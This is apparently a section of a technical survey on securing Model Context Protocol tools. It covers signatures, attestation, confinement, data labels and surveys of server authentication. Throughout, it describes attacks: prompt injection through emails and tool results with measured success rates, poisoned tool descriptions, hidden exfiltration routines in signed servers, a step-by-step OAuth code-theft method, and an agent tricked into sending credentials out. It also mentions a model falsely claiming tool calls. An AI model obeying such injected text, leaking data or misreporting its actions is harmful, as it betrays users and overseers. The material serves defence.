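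The invoice reader's original schema lists three fields but doesn't require any of them, so even an empty result would pass. A stricter version might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 80 },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
    "currency": { "enum": ["EUR", "USD"] },
    "account": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{2}[A-Z0-9]{11,30}$" }
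  },
  "required": ["supplier", "amount", "currency", "account"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The client would now reject a missing currency, an amount written as text, or an account number with a letter in the wrong place, but it would still accept any positive amount. Because the server's author writes the schema, a host that depends on strict limits should keep its own version.

The schema covers only the structured data, but the host can ignore the server's plain-text version of the result and generate the text for the model from the validated data. Error messages are harder to handle. The specification recommends passing them to the model so that it can correct its call, but they are free text, and a malicious server can write anything in them.

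Validation has its own risks. An output schema can use the JSON Schema keyword `$ref` to refer to another schema, which may be at a web address. A client that followed every reference would let an unknown server choose which addresses the client fetches. A complicated schema could also use up the client's computing power. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July 2026 revision added rules for resolving references and limits on the resources that validation may use.

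### Message signatures

TLS protects a result only as far as the machine at the other end of the connection, which is often not the MCP server. A Model Context Protocol proposal gives the example of a load balancer that has to end the TLS connection and read the whole message before choosing a data centre. The load balancer could change the message, and so could a company's own gateway.

TLS also leaves no evidence for a later dispute. TLSNotary (2026), an open-source project for proving what a website sent, explains that the client and the server share the same session key. The company could therefore have written any reply in its own records. If the mail provider denies having confirmed an email, a saved copy of the confirmation proves little. A digital signature solves both problems because only the provider holds the private key.

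MCP doesn't define signatures for results, but UCP's *Message Signatures* shows how they can work. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol, is a standard for shopping through AI agents and can run over MCP. A signed reply works as follows:

1. The merchant's server computes a SHA-256 hash of the exact bytes of its reply and puts the hash in a header.
2. It signs the hash together with the HTTP status and content type, using the internet standard RFC 9421.
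3. The client gets the merchant's public key from the merchant's published profile.
4. The client hashes the reply it received, compares the two hashes and verifies the signature.

A gateway can forward the reply but must not reformat it, since even an extra space changes the hash. Removing a suspicious sentence from a result also breaks the signature, so the gateway has to verify the signature before making the edit. The host then has to trust the gateway's version.

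UCP doesn't require the signature on a reply to cover the request, so a dishonest gateway could answer one request with the genuine reply to another unless the reply identifies its request. The time of signing is also optional by default, which makes old replies harder to spot. UCP recommends signatures for payment and checkout replies but leaves them optional for catalogue searches.

*MCPS*, an individual Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, would wrap MCP messages in signed envelopes that include a timestamp and a random number to prevent replay. The AttestMCP extension uses keyed hashes instead, and *Breaking the Protocol* measured a median delay of 2.4 to 8.3 milliseconds per message. But both sides share the key, so a keyed hash can't show an outsider which of them wrote the message.

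### Signed receipts

A *receipt* is a signed record of a tool call, usually with a status, a timestamp, and hashes of the arguments and the result. What it proves depends on who signs it.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own software creates a receipt for each tool call, using a key that the model can't access. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox without calling the tool, the software can detect that the receipt is missing. The receipts don't show whether the server's answer is true, and anyone who controls the host can forge them.

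Some model providers also sign part of the exchange. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google signs Gemini 3's function calls, while Amazon's Bedrock service logs activity without signing each call. Google's signatures cover the model's request but not the tool's output.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the called service sign a receipt for each call. In the paper's protocol, Sello, the mail server would encrypt the receipt so that only the company could read it, then sign it and publish it in a public log. The company could later find the receipt using a hash of the assistant's access token, even if somebody had tampered with the assistant's records. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28 milliseconds. The test used a simulated log, so these times exclude network delays.

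Figuera designed Sello to expose a dishonest agent or operator, assuming at least one called service is honest. A company that doubts the server's answers has the opposite problem. A receipt would stop the mail provider from denying that it had reported a message as sent, but it wouldn't show that the message went out. The log's operator could also withhold receipts, and as of May 2026 no service had adopted the protocol.

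Figuera considers Signet, a middleware for MCP, the closest existing system. He says its servers sign receipts for their replies with their own keys, but his comparison table lists Signet as lacking signatures by the receiving service.

Users may mistake a signature on a receipt for an endorsement of the tool's answer. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a receipt proxy for MCP, reduces this risk by having no function to sign a model's prose or untrusted text from a tool. Its receipts contain only a hash of the result.

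### Attestation of the running program

A signature shows which key the signer used, but not which program produced the answer. A trusted execution environment identifies the program by measuring the software as it starts. The processor signs a report of this measurement with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The report should also include the key that protects the client's connection. Otherwise an impostor could forward a genuine report from another machine.

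The client has to trust the processor's manufacturer and the security of the processor's design. The client also needs an up-to-date list of approved measurements, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes.

The delays are acceptable if the client doesn't repeat every step for each call. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured 8.3 seconds to attest a platform and 1.6 seconds to attest an agent, and storing the reports can save most of this time. Attesting the user's input and the agent's output added about 0.2 seconds. The whole process took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026), which protects both the main processor and the graphics processor, but neither system is an MCP server.

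Confidential MCP (cMCP), an open-source implementation for MCP, checks tool calls against a policy inside protected hardware and signs a record of each call, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The signed record shows that the approved policy check ran, but not that the policy was good or that the tool's answer was right.

The foundation also warns about physical attacks. One, TEE.fail, extracted signing keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a device that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access, which the mail provider has to its own machines. Attestation therefore protects the company better against a rogue administrator working remotely than against a dishonest provider.

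### Proof that data came from a website

Suppose an invoice is in dollars, and the invoice reader converts the amount using an exchange rate from a central bank's website. The company might want proof that the rate came from the bank. The bank's website uses TLS, so its replies carry no signature that the invoice reader could pass on.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes DECO, in which the invoice reader and an independent *notary* set up the TLS connection together, so that neither has the whole session key and the reader can't forge a reply. In TLSNotary, which works this way, the notary signs a record of the session without seeing its contents. The reader can later reveal the exchange rate and keep the rest private, and the bank doesn't have to change anything.

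*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) tested TLSNotary on calls to language models. The first call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds without a notary and 2.5 seconds with one. By the 32nd message, a call with a notary took 6.6 seconds, because each call sent the whole conversation again. For four of the five models tested, calls with a notary took more than three times as long as direct calls by the 32nd message, although the paper describes the total time as typically less than that. A request for an exchange rate doesn't carry a growing conversation, so its delay should stay closer to the first call's.

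The amount of data each session can carry is also limited. The notary that Grigor and colleagues ran themselves handled 64 kilobytes in each direction, which is enough for an exchange rate but too little for many PDFs.

Anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the notary, because a dishonest notary could help the invoice reader forge a reply. ClawPay, a payment service that offers such proofs for MCP tool calls, says anyone can independently verify them. Anyone can check the notary's signature, but TLSNotary stresses that the proof convinces only people who trust the notary. Grigor and colleagues warn that their system doesn't prevent someone from reusing an old proof. For exchange rates, the company should therefore require a date in the part that the invoice reader reveals.

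TLSNotary (2026) describes an alternative, proxy mode, in which the party checking the proof relays the connection. The company could run this relay itself instead of relying on an outside notary. The remaining risk is that someone hijacks the network route between the relay and the bank and substitutes a fake website. PSE, the Ethereum group that develops TLSNotary, planned its first production-ready version for the second half of 2026.

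### Running the tool again

A tool is *deterministic* if it always returns the same output for the same input. If the invoice reader is deterministic, the company can run the approved version again on another machine and compare the results. A difference would show that one machine had malfunctioned or that somebody had altered a result. This check requires one extra run, and the company has to trust only its second machine.

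If several outside parties run the tool instead, the company has to trust most of them. Cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly would avoid the extra runs, but Grigor and colleagues estimate that these proofs take 100 to 10,000 times as long as the program itself. This makes them practical only for very small programs.

A mail search is harder to repeat because the mailbox keeps changing. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore has its tools store unalterable copies of the sources they read. Its system also records errors, empty results and repeated attempts, so an auditor can, for example, tell a failed search from one that found nothing.

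### An invoice for 12,400 euros

Suppose the paper supplier sends an invoice for 12,400 euros, but the invoice reader drops a zero and returns 1,240. Suppose also that the reader signs its results and runs in protected hardware, which gives the checks their best chance of catching the error.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Package hash | Passes | The company approved this version |
| Signature on the result | Passes | The reader really returned 1,240 |
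| Hash of the PDF in the receipt | Passes | The reader opened the right file |
| Output schema | Passes | 1,240 is a positive number |
| Attestation | Passes | The approved program was running |
| Second run of the same program | Passes | The program makes the same mistake again |
| Reading by a different program | Fails | The other program finds 12,400 |
| Comparison with the PDF by an employee | Fails | The invoice shows 12,400 |

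The host could also have the reader return the net amount and the tax, then check that they add up to the total. JSON Schema can't express this check, so the host would need its own code. If the invoice lists 10,000 euros plus 2,400 in tax, the check would catch a zero missing from the total alone. But if the reader misplaces the decimal point in all three amounts, it returns 1,000, 240 and 1,240, which pass the check.

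A second reading of a PDF helps only if it is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. Two programs that use the same PDF library may both drop the same zero from an amount, and a language model given the first answer may repeat it. A better choice is a program that reads an image of the page without access to the first result. This could also expose a PDF whose hidden text gives a different amount from the visible page.

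A purchase order for 12,400 euros would be even better evidence, because it comes from the company's own records and could also expose an invoice for the wrong amount. Checking twice makes sense for any invoice that leads to a payment, though it may be too much work for every document.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on MCP systems from unintended errors. Comparing the tool's output with the invoice catches both, whether the invoice reader lost the zero by accident or its developer wrote code to remove it.

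### Injection through results

A result can be accurate and still contain an attack. To poison a tool, an attacker has to control its definition, but to inject instructions through results, they only need to write something that a tool will return, such as an email to the user or a sentence in a PDF. If the mail provider signed the result, the signature would be valid, because the server returned exactly what the attacker wrote.

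An output schema limits how much text an attacker can insert. The `amount` field can't contain a sentence, but `supplier` can contain 80 characters of text, and an email body has to be free text. Gaire and colleagues describe how a planted document could mislead a model into treating the deletion of a database as permitted.

Ordinary code can follow the common advice to treat tool outputs as data and never as instructions. If the employee asks the assistant to email the amount to accounts, the host's code could copy the validated number into the email without showing the model the supplier field. The advice is harder to apply when the model has to read the output, as it does to summarise an email, because it receives data and instructions as the same kind of text.

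The specification also requires servers to sanitise their outputs. Sanitising works well for content with a recognisable form, such as program code hidden in a web page. But instructions to a model can use any wording, so a server can't remove them by searching for forbidden words.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, about half of the attacks through manipulated tool responses succeeded. Attacks adapted from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks for injection through retrieved data, succeeded 51.2% and 38.7% of the time, respectively. Telling the models never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success rate of attacks that spread between servers only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

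Those tests used models from 2024, so current ones may do much better. Newer models may also vary as much in resisting these attacks as they did in resisting poisoned definitions in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. A model that resists poisoned definitions won't necessarily resist a convincing email, so a company choosing a model should test it with attacks placed in the emails and documents its assistant will read.

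Filters are weak here for the same reason they are weak for tool definitions, which is that attackers can keep rewording the text, as Li and colleagues did automatically. Results are also harder to review than definitions, because an administrator can read a changed definition before approving it, but a filter has to classify every email as it arrives. Many honest emails also contain instructions. "Please forward this invoice to accounts" could be a normal request from a colleague or the start of a fraud, and the wording alone may not show which.

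## What can a correctly signed tool still do, and how can the damage be limited?

An attacker who hides instructions in an email needs the model to follow them, but the developer of an installed server can add harmful code directly. Suppose the invoice reader's developer adds a hidden routine that keeps a copy of every PDF, then signs and publishes the new version. The signature covers the whole program, including that routine, so the company's check succeeds, because it only shows who published the program and not what the program does when it runs.

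The developer may not know about the routine, because it could come from another package that the invoice reader loads. A maintainer can also add such code, as with the backdoor found in 2024 in signed releases of XZ, a compression tool used in many Linux systems.

Testing before installation finds only some of the code hidden in signed tools. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, wrote 52 signed releases of MCP servers that did their advertised job but contained hidden code. Once they had disguised the code, an automated scan flagged only one release. A trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28. The trial missed, for example, code that waited for a later call or a certain document. A company therefore has to limit the damage an approved server can do.

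### Two leaks through a permitted address

Suppose the next version of the invoice reader sends scanned PDFs to a text-recognition service at `ocr.example`, an address the company permits. The reader may send ordinary supplier invoices there, but not a law firm's invoice that reveals a planned takeover, so it processes that one on the laptop.

Local servers usually keep running between calls, so a hidden routine could hold the law firm's invoice in memory. When the employee later opens an invoice from the paper supplier, the routine could add the law firm's invoice to the request to `ocr.example`. The address is on the company's list, and the employee asked for nothing unusual. Restarting the server before each call would erase the stored invoice.

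Restarting wouldn't help if the employee asked the reader to compare the paper supplier's invoice with a confidential contract. The server needs both documents for this call, but it should send only the invoice to the recognition service. A hidden routine could copy the contract into the same request without storing anything.

Aun and colleagues trace both leaks to the false assumption that a call sends each destination only the data that destination is allowed to see. They call this assumption *invocation purity*.

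### Least privilege and confinement

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task requires. The offline invoice reader needs to read one PDF but doesn't need the rest of the laptop's files, the passwords in its settings or a network connection. *Confinement* means the operating system enforces these limits, whatever the program tries to do.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's permission system to MCP servers. Each server has a manifest listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or contacting the internet. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders and addresses. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that blocks access to everything else.

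In one test, a server built to steal a private login key read the key and sent it away when it ran without AgentBound. When AgentBound blocked network access, the server could still read the key but couldn't send it, and when AgentBound also limited file access, the server couldn't read the key. AgentBound also stopped a fake Google Maps server from secretly switching to an attacker's address. Its container added a few hundred milliseconds to startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to each operation after that.

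Manifests take work to write, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them from the source code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers, but about three-quarters never answered. The reported accuracy of 80.9% works out to 17 acceptances among 21 final verdicts. A comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote for 48 servers is better evidence. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 entries.

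AgentBound installs the server's package before it switches on the network limits. Malware that runs during installation, as in the Tensorlake attack, could therefore use the network while it already has access to the approved folders. A company could avoid this by installing its reviewed copy of the package in advance.

Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026) describes a free, ready-made platform that confines each server to its own container, without access to the laptop's credentials. This works even for a server published only as a package, like the invoice reader. The isolation is easy to set up, but identity checks and audit logs require connecting the platform to the company's login and monitoring systems.

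Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, released in May 2026, enforces limits inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small, checked programs there. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that such a program can run at a security decision point and return an error to block a sensitive operation before it completes. Other eBPF programs run only after an event, so they can record it but not prevent it.

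Aun and colleagues ran all seven MCPGuard configurations against hidden code, with three trials of each attack. The session had six calls involving personnel, board, finance and public documents. The four configurations with active eBPF programs blocked every direct connection to an unlisted address. But the attack that carried data between calls succeeded in every trial against all seven configurations, by hiding the data in a request to the permitted recognition service. One configuration reapplied its rules at each call, but this didn't help because the server kept its memory between calls.

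There were only three trials, but the result follows from MCPGuard's design, which restricts the addresses a server may contact but not the documents a request may contain. A list of permitted addresses showed the same limit against 91 attacks generated with the help of a language model. It stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's address and none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

Anthropic has had a similar problem in Cowork, its agent for office work. *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), a post for the gateway vendor Zuplo, reports that data escaped through `api.anthropic.com`, which was on Cowork's own list of permitted addresses. Many servers need some addresses to be permitted. In the manifests drafted for AgentBound, 83.1% of servers needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files.

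Confinement also can't stop an attack that works through the model. AgentBound failed against a time server whose poisoned description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool. The time server itself did nothing that its manifest forbade.

### Labels on data

A host can also track how confidential each piece of data is. CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems from 2025, attach a label to every tool reply and check it before the agent passes the data on. For example, the host could label an invoice's text "finance", then let the assistant send it to the accounts department but not post it on a public blog. Ordinary code makes this decision, so an injected instruction can't override it.

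Labels control what the agent forwards. They don't affect requests that a server sends over its own connection, such as the invoice reader's request to `ocr.example`.

A label can also be wrong. According to Aun and colleagues, CaMeL and FIDES derive the label mainly from the tool's identity and the inputs of the current call. In a test of CaMeL, a tool received a private email in one call and returned its text in the next call, which had only public inputs. CaMeL labelled the returned text public and allowed it to be sent to an untrusted recipient, although it refused to send the email directly.

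This worked only if someone had first declared that the tool had no side effects, because CaMeL blocks undeclared tools by default in this situation. The test also used plans written by hand, not by a model. Aun and colleagues had no FIDES code to test, so their criticism of FIDES rests on its published description.

### Germline execution

The alternative that Aun and colleagues propose is to control which data the server's code can see. They call it *germline execution*, and it works as follows:

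1. The host starts the server in a confined process, the *germline*, which loads the code but never receives user data.
2. For each call, a trusted program called the *broker* groups the possible recipients, including the assistant, by the documents they may see. It separates recipients further if one may not see another's replies.
3. The broker makes a temporary copy of the germline for each group and gives it only that group's documents.
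4. The copies have no network access. They ask the broker to send their requests, and it delivers a request only from the copy that belongs to the recipient's group.
5. The broker passes the result to the assistant and destroys the copies.

When the employee compares the invoice with the contract, the broker makes two copies of the tool. The copy that contacts `ocr.example` gets the invoice but only the contract's name. The copy that answers the assistant gets both documents, but the broker never delivers its request to `ocr.example`. If that request matches the one the first copy sent, the broker gives the second copy the recorded reply. A mismatch may be a sign of hidden code, though random numbers or stored data can also cause one.

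The hidden routine still runs, but the copy that can reach the recognition service contains no contract for it to steal. That copy also contains no invoice from an earlier call, because the broker destroyed the earlier copies.

Some honest tools need to keep information between calls, such as a login session. The broker labels this information and stores it separately for each level of access, so a later copy of the tool receives only what its recipients may see. A tool that keeps the information only in its own memory loses it after each call.

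### The 153 attack runs

To compare defences, Aun and colleagues ran 51 attack cases three times against each one, for 153 runs per defence. They put random marker strings in the protected documents and counted a leak whenever a marker reached a recipient that wasn't supposed to see it. The first four rows of the table add one defence at a time.

| Defence | Runs with a leak | Rate |
|---|---|---|
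| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, with labels on replies | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, with confined files and addresses | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, with a fresh process for each call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline with one copy per call, holding all the data | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

Labels did not stop any leaks by the tools themselves. They improved the result by six runs, and in all six the agent had forwarded the protected data. Confinement and fresh processes helped far more. The 5.9% comes from the researchers' own system with its separate copies switched off, so the best result for a conventional defence is 9.8%.

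MCPGuard was not part of these 153 runs, but a separate test compared it with other defenses against the attack that carries data between calls. Signature pinning, confinement combined with labels, and MCPGuard's two strongest configurations each leaked in all three trials, while germline execution leaked in none.

The team that designed germline execution also wrote the attacks and built its own versions of the confinement and label defences. The percentages depend on how many attacks of each kind the team included, so they don't measure how often real servers would leak data. The detector could read markers in several common encodings but might miss those in other encodings. An independent group should repeat the tests with attacks designed to break the germline.

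Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a fresh process. In the test's ordinary workload, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy. A call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds, only slightly faster than the 103 milliseconds for a fresh process. When a model chose the tool calls, a typical task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds with the other defences.

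The prototype supports Python servers on Linux. It ran four official MCP servers without changes to their code and got the same outputs, apart from the current time. It couldn't run the invoice reader, which is a JavaScript package.

### What the proof assumes

Aun and colleagues also prove that a recipient can't learn the contents of documents it isn't allowed to see. Each document *x* has a set of labels ℓ(*x*), and each recipient *d* has a set of labels *c*(*d*) that it may see. The recipient may receive the document only if ℓ(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*), that is, if every label on the document is also in the recipient's set. If the contract has the label "legal" and `ocr.example` may see only "finance", the contract must stay on the laptop.

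The proof follows a request backwards. Only one copy of the server can reach `ocr.example`. That copy starts without user data, and everything it receives afterwards is something `ocr.example` may see. Its requests therefore can't depend on the contract, whatever the hidden code does. This argument rests on five assumptions:

- The copies can communicate only through the broker. The proof leaves out signals sent through timing. Running the copies one after another reduced one such channel from about 38–48 bits per second to at most 0.61.
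- The germline contains no user data. The broker checks it for extra threads, open connections and shared memory before making each copy.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the signature check and the company's labels are correct. If somebody labels the contract "public", the system will let it out.
- Tool arguments and document names are public. A file named `takeover-legal-fees.pdf` could reveal the takeover even if its contents stay protected.
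- A reply from an outside service might contain anything that the service was allowed to see, so the broker labels it accordingly.

The proof covers only data disclosure. A tool could still send a harmful command, such as a request to delete a file, to a permitted address.

### Human confirmation

The employee can catch some harmful actions that automatic limits allow, such as an email to the wrong person. But consent fatigue affects these decisions too. According to figures relayed by nate, Anthropic's users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number of requests grew. That approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

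Confinement can reduce how often users are asked for permission. Anthropic let its coding agent, Claude Code, read files and write inside the project folder but denied it network access, which cut permission requests by 84%. The office assistant could similarly let the invoice reader open an approved PDF without asking, and ask only before emailing outsiders, making payments or changing a supplier's bank details.

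The host's own code should build the confirmation dialog and show the full recipient, text and attachments, unlike the dialogs in Invariant Labs' experiments. A safer default for the mail server is to let the assistant create drafts and have the employee send them.

Confirmation can't catch everything, because the employee sees the call to `read_invoice` but not the request that the invoice reader then sends to `ocr.example`. An attacker can also trick an employee into starting a harmful task. In a test at Anthropic, a red team playing the attacker tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. An employee who has started such a task may well confirm it too, but a network block would stop the transfer.

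Relying on the model to refuse is also risky. Claude Opus 4.7 followed about 0.1% of injected instructions on the first attempt in one benchmark, but an attacker who could adapt over a hundred attempts succeeded 5% to 6% of the time.

### Limits for the invoice reader

The company's best choice is the offline version of the invoice reader, because it has no permitted address through which to leak data. The version with online text recognition needs more protection:

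| Question | Offline version | Version with online recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Which data may it see? | The PDF for the current call | The PDF for the current call, if the recognition service may see it |
| Which hosts may it contact? | None | `ocr.example` only |
| What may it keep between calls? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Where could data still leak? | In its output | In its output and in requests to `ocr.example` |
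| What could it falsify? | The supplier, amount or bank account | The supplier, amount or bank account |

The host can enforce the first and third rows by copying one PDF into an empty folder, starting a fresh process with read-only access to that folder, and stopping the process after the call. Giving the reader the whole invoices folder would be easier, but a hidden routine could then put part of the law firm's invoice into a result about paper. A writable folder would also let the routine save data for a later call.

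Even without a network connection, the PDF reader can leak data through its output. The 80-character `supplier` field can hold a sentence from a confidential invoice, which would reach an outsider if the assistant emailed them the result. The host can prevent most of these leaks by accepting only names from the company's supplier list. Running the reader in a fresh process for each PDF also limits any leak to the current document.

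None of these limits stops the reader tool from replacing the supplier's bank account number with its developer's. For a company that pays invoices, this could cost more than a leaked PDF, and the output would look normal. So the accounts department still has to check the account number against its own records, and should confirm any change by calling a phone number it already has.

### Remote servers

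The mail server runs on the provider's machines, so the company can't put it in a container or give it a fresh process. The host controls only what it sends, so it can request a token that permits reading and drafting but not sending, restrict the tools, and leave unnecessary data out of each call. None of this stops an approved server from misusing the tools it is allowed to offer, a limit Metere acknowledges in his own admission system.

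The provider already stores the company's email, so the additional risk comes mainly from information the assistant adds from other sources. A search for the law firm's name and "takeover" could reveal the plan before anyone has written an email about it. The host should therefore check search terms as well as messages and attachments.

Replies can also expose confidential data, because a remote server can store a document from one call and return part of it in another. Aun and colleagues therefore assume that every reply may contain the most confidential data the server was allowed to receive. In their test, this stopped a remote tool from leaking two protected items that ordinary labels had missed, but it also blocked all three of an honest tool's public posts, two of which ordinary labels had allowed. If the company applied the rule to its mail server, the assistant would need an employee's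 approval to quote even a press release from the mailbox on the public website.

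## How far do deployed servers and clients apply these checks?

Authorization is optional in MCP, so the specification is a poor guide to how well real servers are protected. Four researchers or teams have measured the share of remote servers that let anyone use their tools, and their figures range from 9% to 53%.

### Remote servers without a login

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent an MCP handshake to 28,715 candidates, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. Of these, 40.6% required no authentication, 30.5% used OAuth, and 29.0% used a fixed token or API key.

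*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) scanned servers from 11 sources four times between 15 and 24 July 2026. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) tried 179 addresses from the official registry and Smithery. The newest figure comes from *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), a post on a cloud engineer's blog that uses data from AllMCPs, a server directory.

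| Source | Date | Servers counted | No login required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | 40.6% |
| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | 464 live servers | 22.8% |
| Sohail | June 2025, possibly later | 76 reachable servers | 9.2% |
| Aleinikov | Published December 2026 | 8,774 remote servers | 53% |

Sohail's figure is low because 56 of his 76 servers were on Smithery, which puts its own login in front of the servers it hosts. None of those 56 let him list its tools without logging in, compared with 7 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. (His paper dates the measurements to June 2025 but cites a 2026 version of the scanner.)

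Padilla's best-known figure, 91.8%, is much higher than the one in the table. It is the share of the 414 servers he tested in depth that lacked OAuth, including those protected by an API key. He had already excluded servers that answered his first message with an authentication error, which skewed the sample toward servers without authentication.

An open server can be harmless. One that searches public documentation may not need a login, and most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. But one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use, and it gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run commands on the server's machine without requiring a login.

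Many of the servers in these counts are also short-lived or abandoned. Sohail could reach only 76 of his 179 addresses, and 41.6% of the servers Padilla found on 21 July were gone three days later. The riskiest servers lasted longer, and only 9 of the 41 that Padilla rated critical had disappeared.

### Servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, and found at least one flaw in every one of them. The most common, in 114 servers, was in Dynamic Client Registration, the automatic way of registering clients that MCP has since deprecated but still allows. These servers accepted any return address from anyone. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

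1. The attacker registers a client and gives their own web address as the place to send authorization codes.
2. The attacker sends an employee a login link for that client.
3. The employee logs in on the provider's genuine page and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token.

PKCE doesn't help here, because the attacker created the request and knows its secret. The employee might notice a suspicious return address on the consent page, but 72 of the 119 servers didn't show the address. In addition, 81 servers accepted logins without PKCE or with a weaker form of it. If the authorization server doesn't require PKCE, an attacker can leave it out of the request.

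The 119 servers aren't typical of all servers with OAuth. The tests required automatic registration, so the researchers chose only servers that offered it, and every server in the sample therefore had the feature behind the most common flaw. The researchers also dropped 316 servers that they couldn't test because of company access controls, and those servers may well be among the best protected.

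### What the code of open-source servers shows

Astrix, which sells security for the credentials software uses, studied how servers log in to the services behind them (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*). It used a language model to read the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, about 30% of which turned out not to be real servers. Of the real servers, 88% needed credentials. This total includes the 53% of real servers that used long-lived API keys or access tokens, the 8.5% that used OAuth, and the 26.4% that the model couldn't classify.

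The 8.5% can't be compared with the 30.5% from Zhou and colleagues, who measured how clients log in to a server. A README may also be outdated or incomplete. Under MCP, local servers are supposed to get API keys from environment variables, although Astrix presents it as a problem that 79% of keys reach the server this way. The greater danger is a key that never expires and sits unencrypted in a settings file.

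In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined server code for *caller identity confusion*, in which a server gets permission once and then acts on it for anyone who calls. For example, a server might log in to a company's Slack workspace when it starts and then post messages for any caller without checking who is asking.

Researchers analysed the code of 6,137 open-source servers and ran some of them on their own machines. They classed 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure and 2,554 as secure. The other 737 are in neither group, so 53% of the classified servers were insecure. The rate was no lower for popular projects. About 65% of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were insecure.

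These percentages don't show how many servers an attacker could exploit, because the researchers didn't test live deployments. If the invoice reader exchanges messages only with the assistant that launched it, it has no other caller to mistake for that assistant. The same code would be dangerous on a shared server that 500 employees can reach. The researchers recommend tying permission to a session created during the `initialize` handshake, but the July revision removed both sessions and the handshake. A server now has to check the caller's token on every request.

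Searches of the code flag far more flaws than turn out to be exploitable. In a separate check of 87 popular projects, Huang and colleagues found that 8 had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands. The security company Trend Micro used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories for vulnerabilities. Oliveira and Fiser report in *Hunt Them All* that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. This is a share of suspected flaws, so it doesn't show how many servers are safe.

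### What hosts do before a tool call

*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) used an AI coding agent to trace how the code of 41 open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 SDKs for building agents) handles a model's tool calls. A second agent from another vendor repeated the work for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result each time.

By default, 32 of the 41 hosts run an ordinary tool call without asking the user. These include all 16 SDKs, seven of which have an approval option that the developer must turn on. Seven hosts, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, always ask first. The study covers default settings in specific versions of the code, so it doesn't show how many developers or users turn approval on. It also leaves out closed products such as Claude Desktop.

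A server can mark a tool as destructive, but this made no difference in 39 of the hosts. Hosts are right not to trust a server that calls its own tool harmless, but asking for confirmation when a server marks a tool as destructive does little harm if the server is wrong.

Asking the user isn't enough if the dialog hides what matters. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), published in March, compares seven hosts under four types of attack. One attack resembled Invariant Labs' adding tool, which steals files through a spare argument:

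| Host | Rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Unsafe | It read both secret files and passed on their contents without a warning |
| Gemini CLI | Partly safe | It ran the tool and showed only some of the arguments |
| Langflow | Partly safe | It showed only some of the arguments and protected files inconsistently |
| Cline | Safe | It warned the user and refused to read the files |
| Continue | Safe | It refused to read the files |

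Cline's warning began "I need to address an important security concern", which suggests that the model generated it rather than a fixed check in the application. If so, the same version of Cline could fail with another model.

A single approval can also cover more than the user intended. OX Security tested Claude Code with Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, a malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file of secrets and got it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that the option works as documented, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. A newer model might have noticed the second request, but the permission would still have allowed it.

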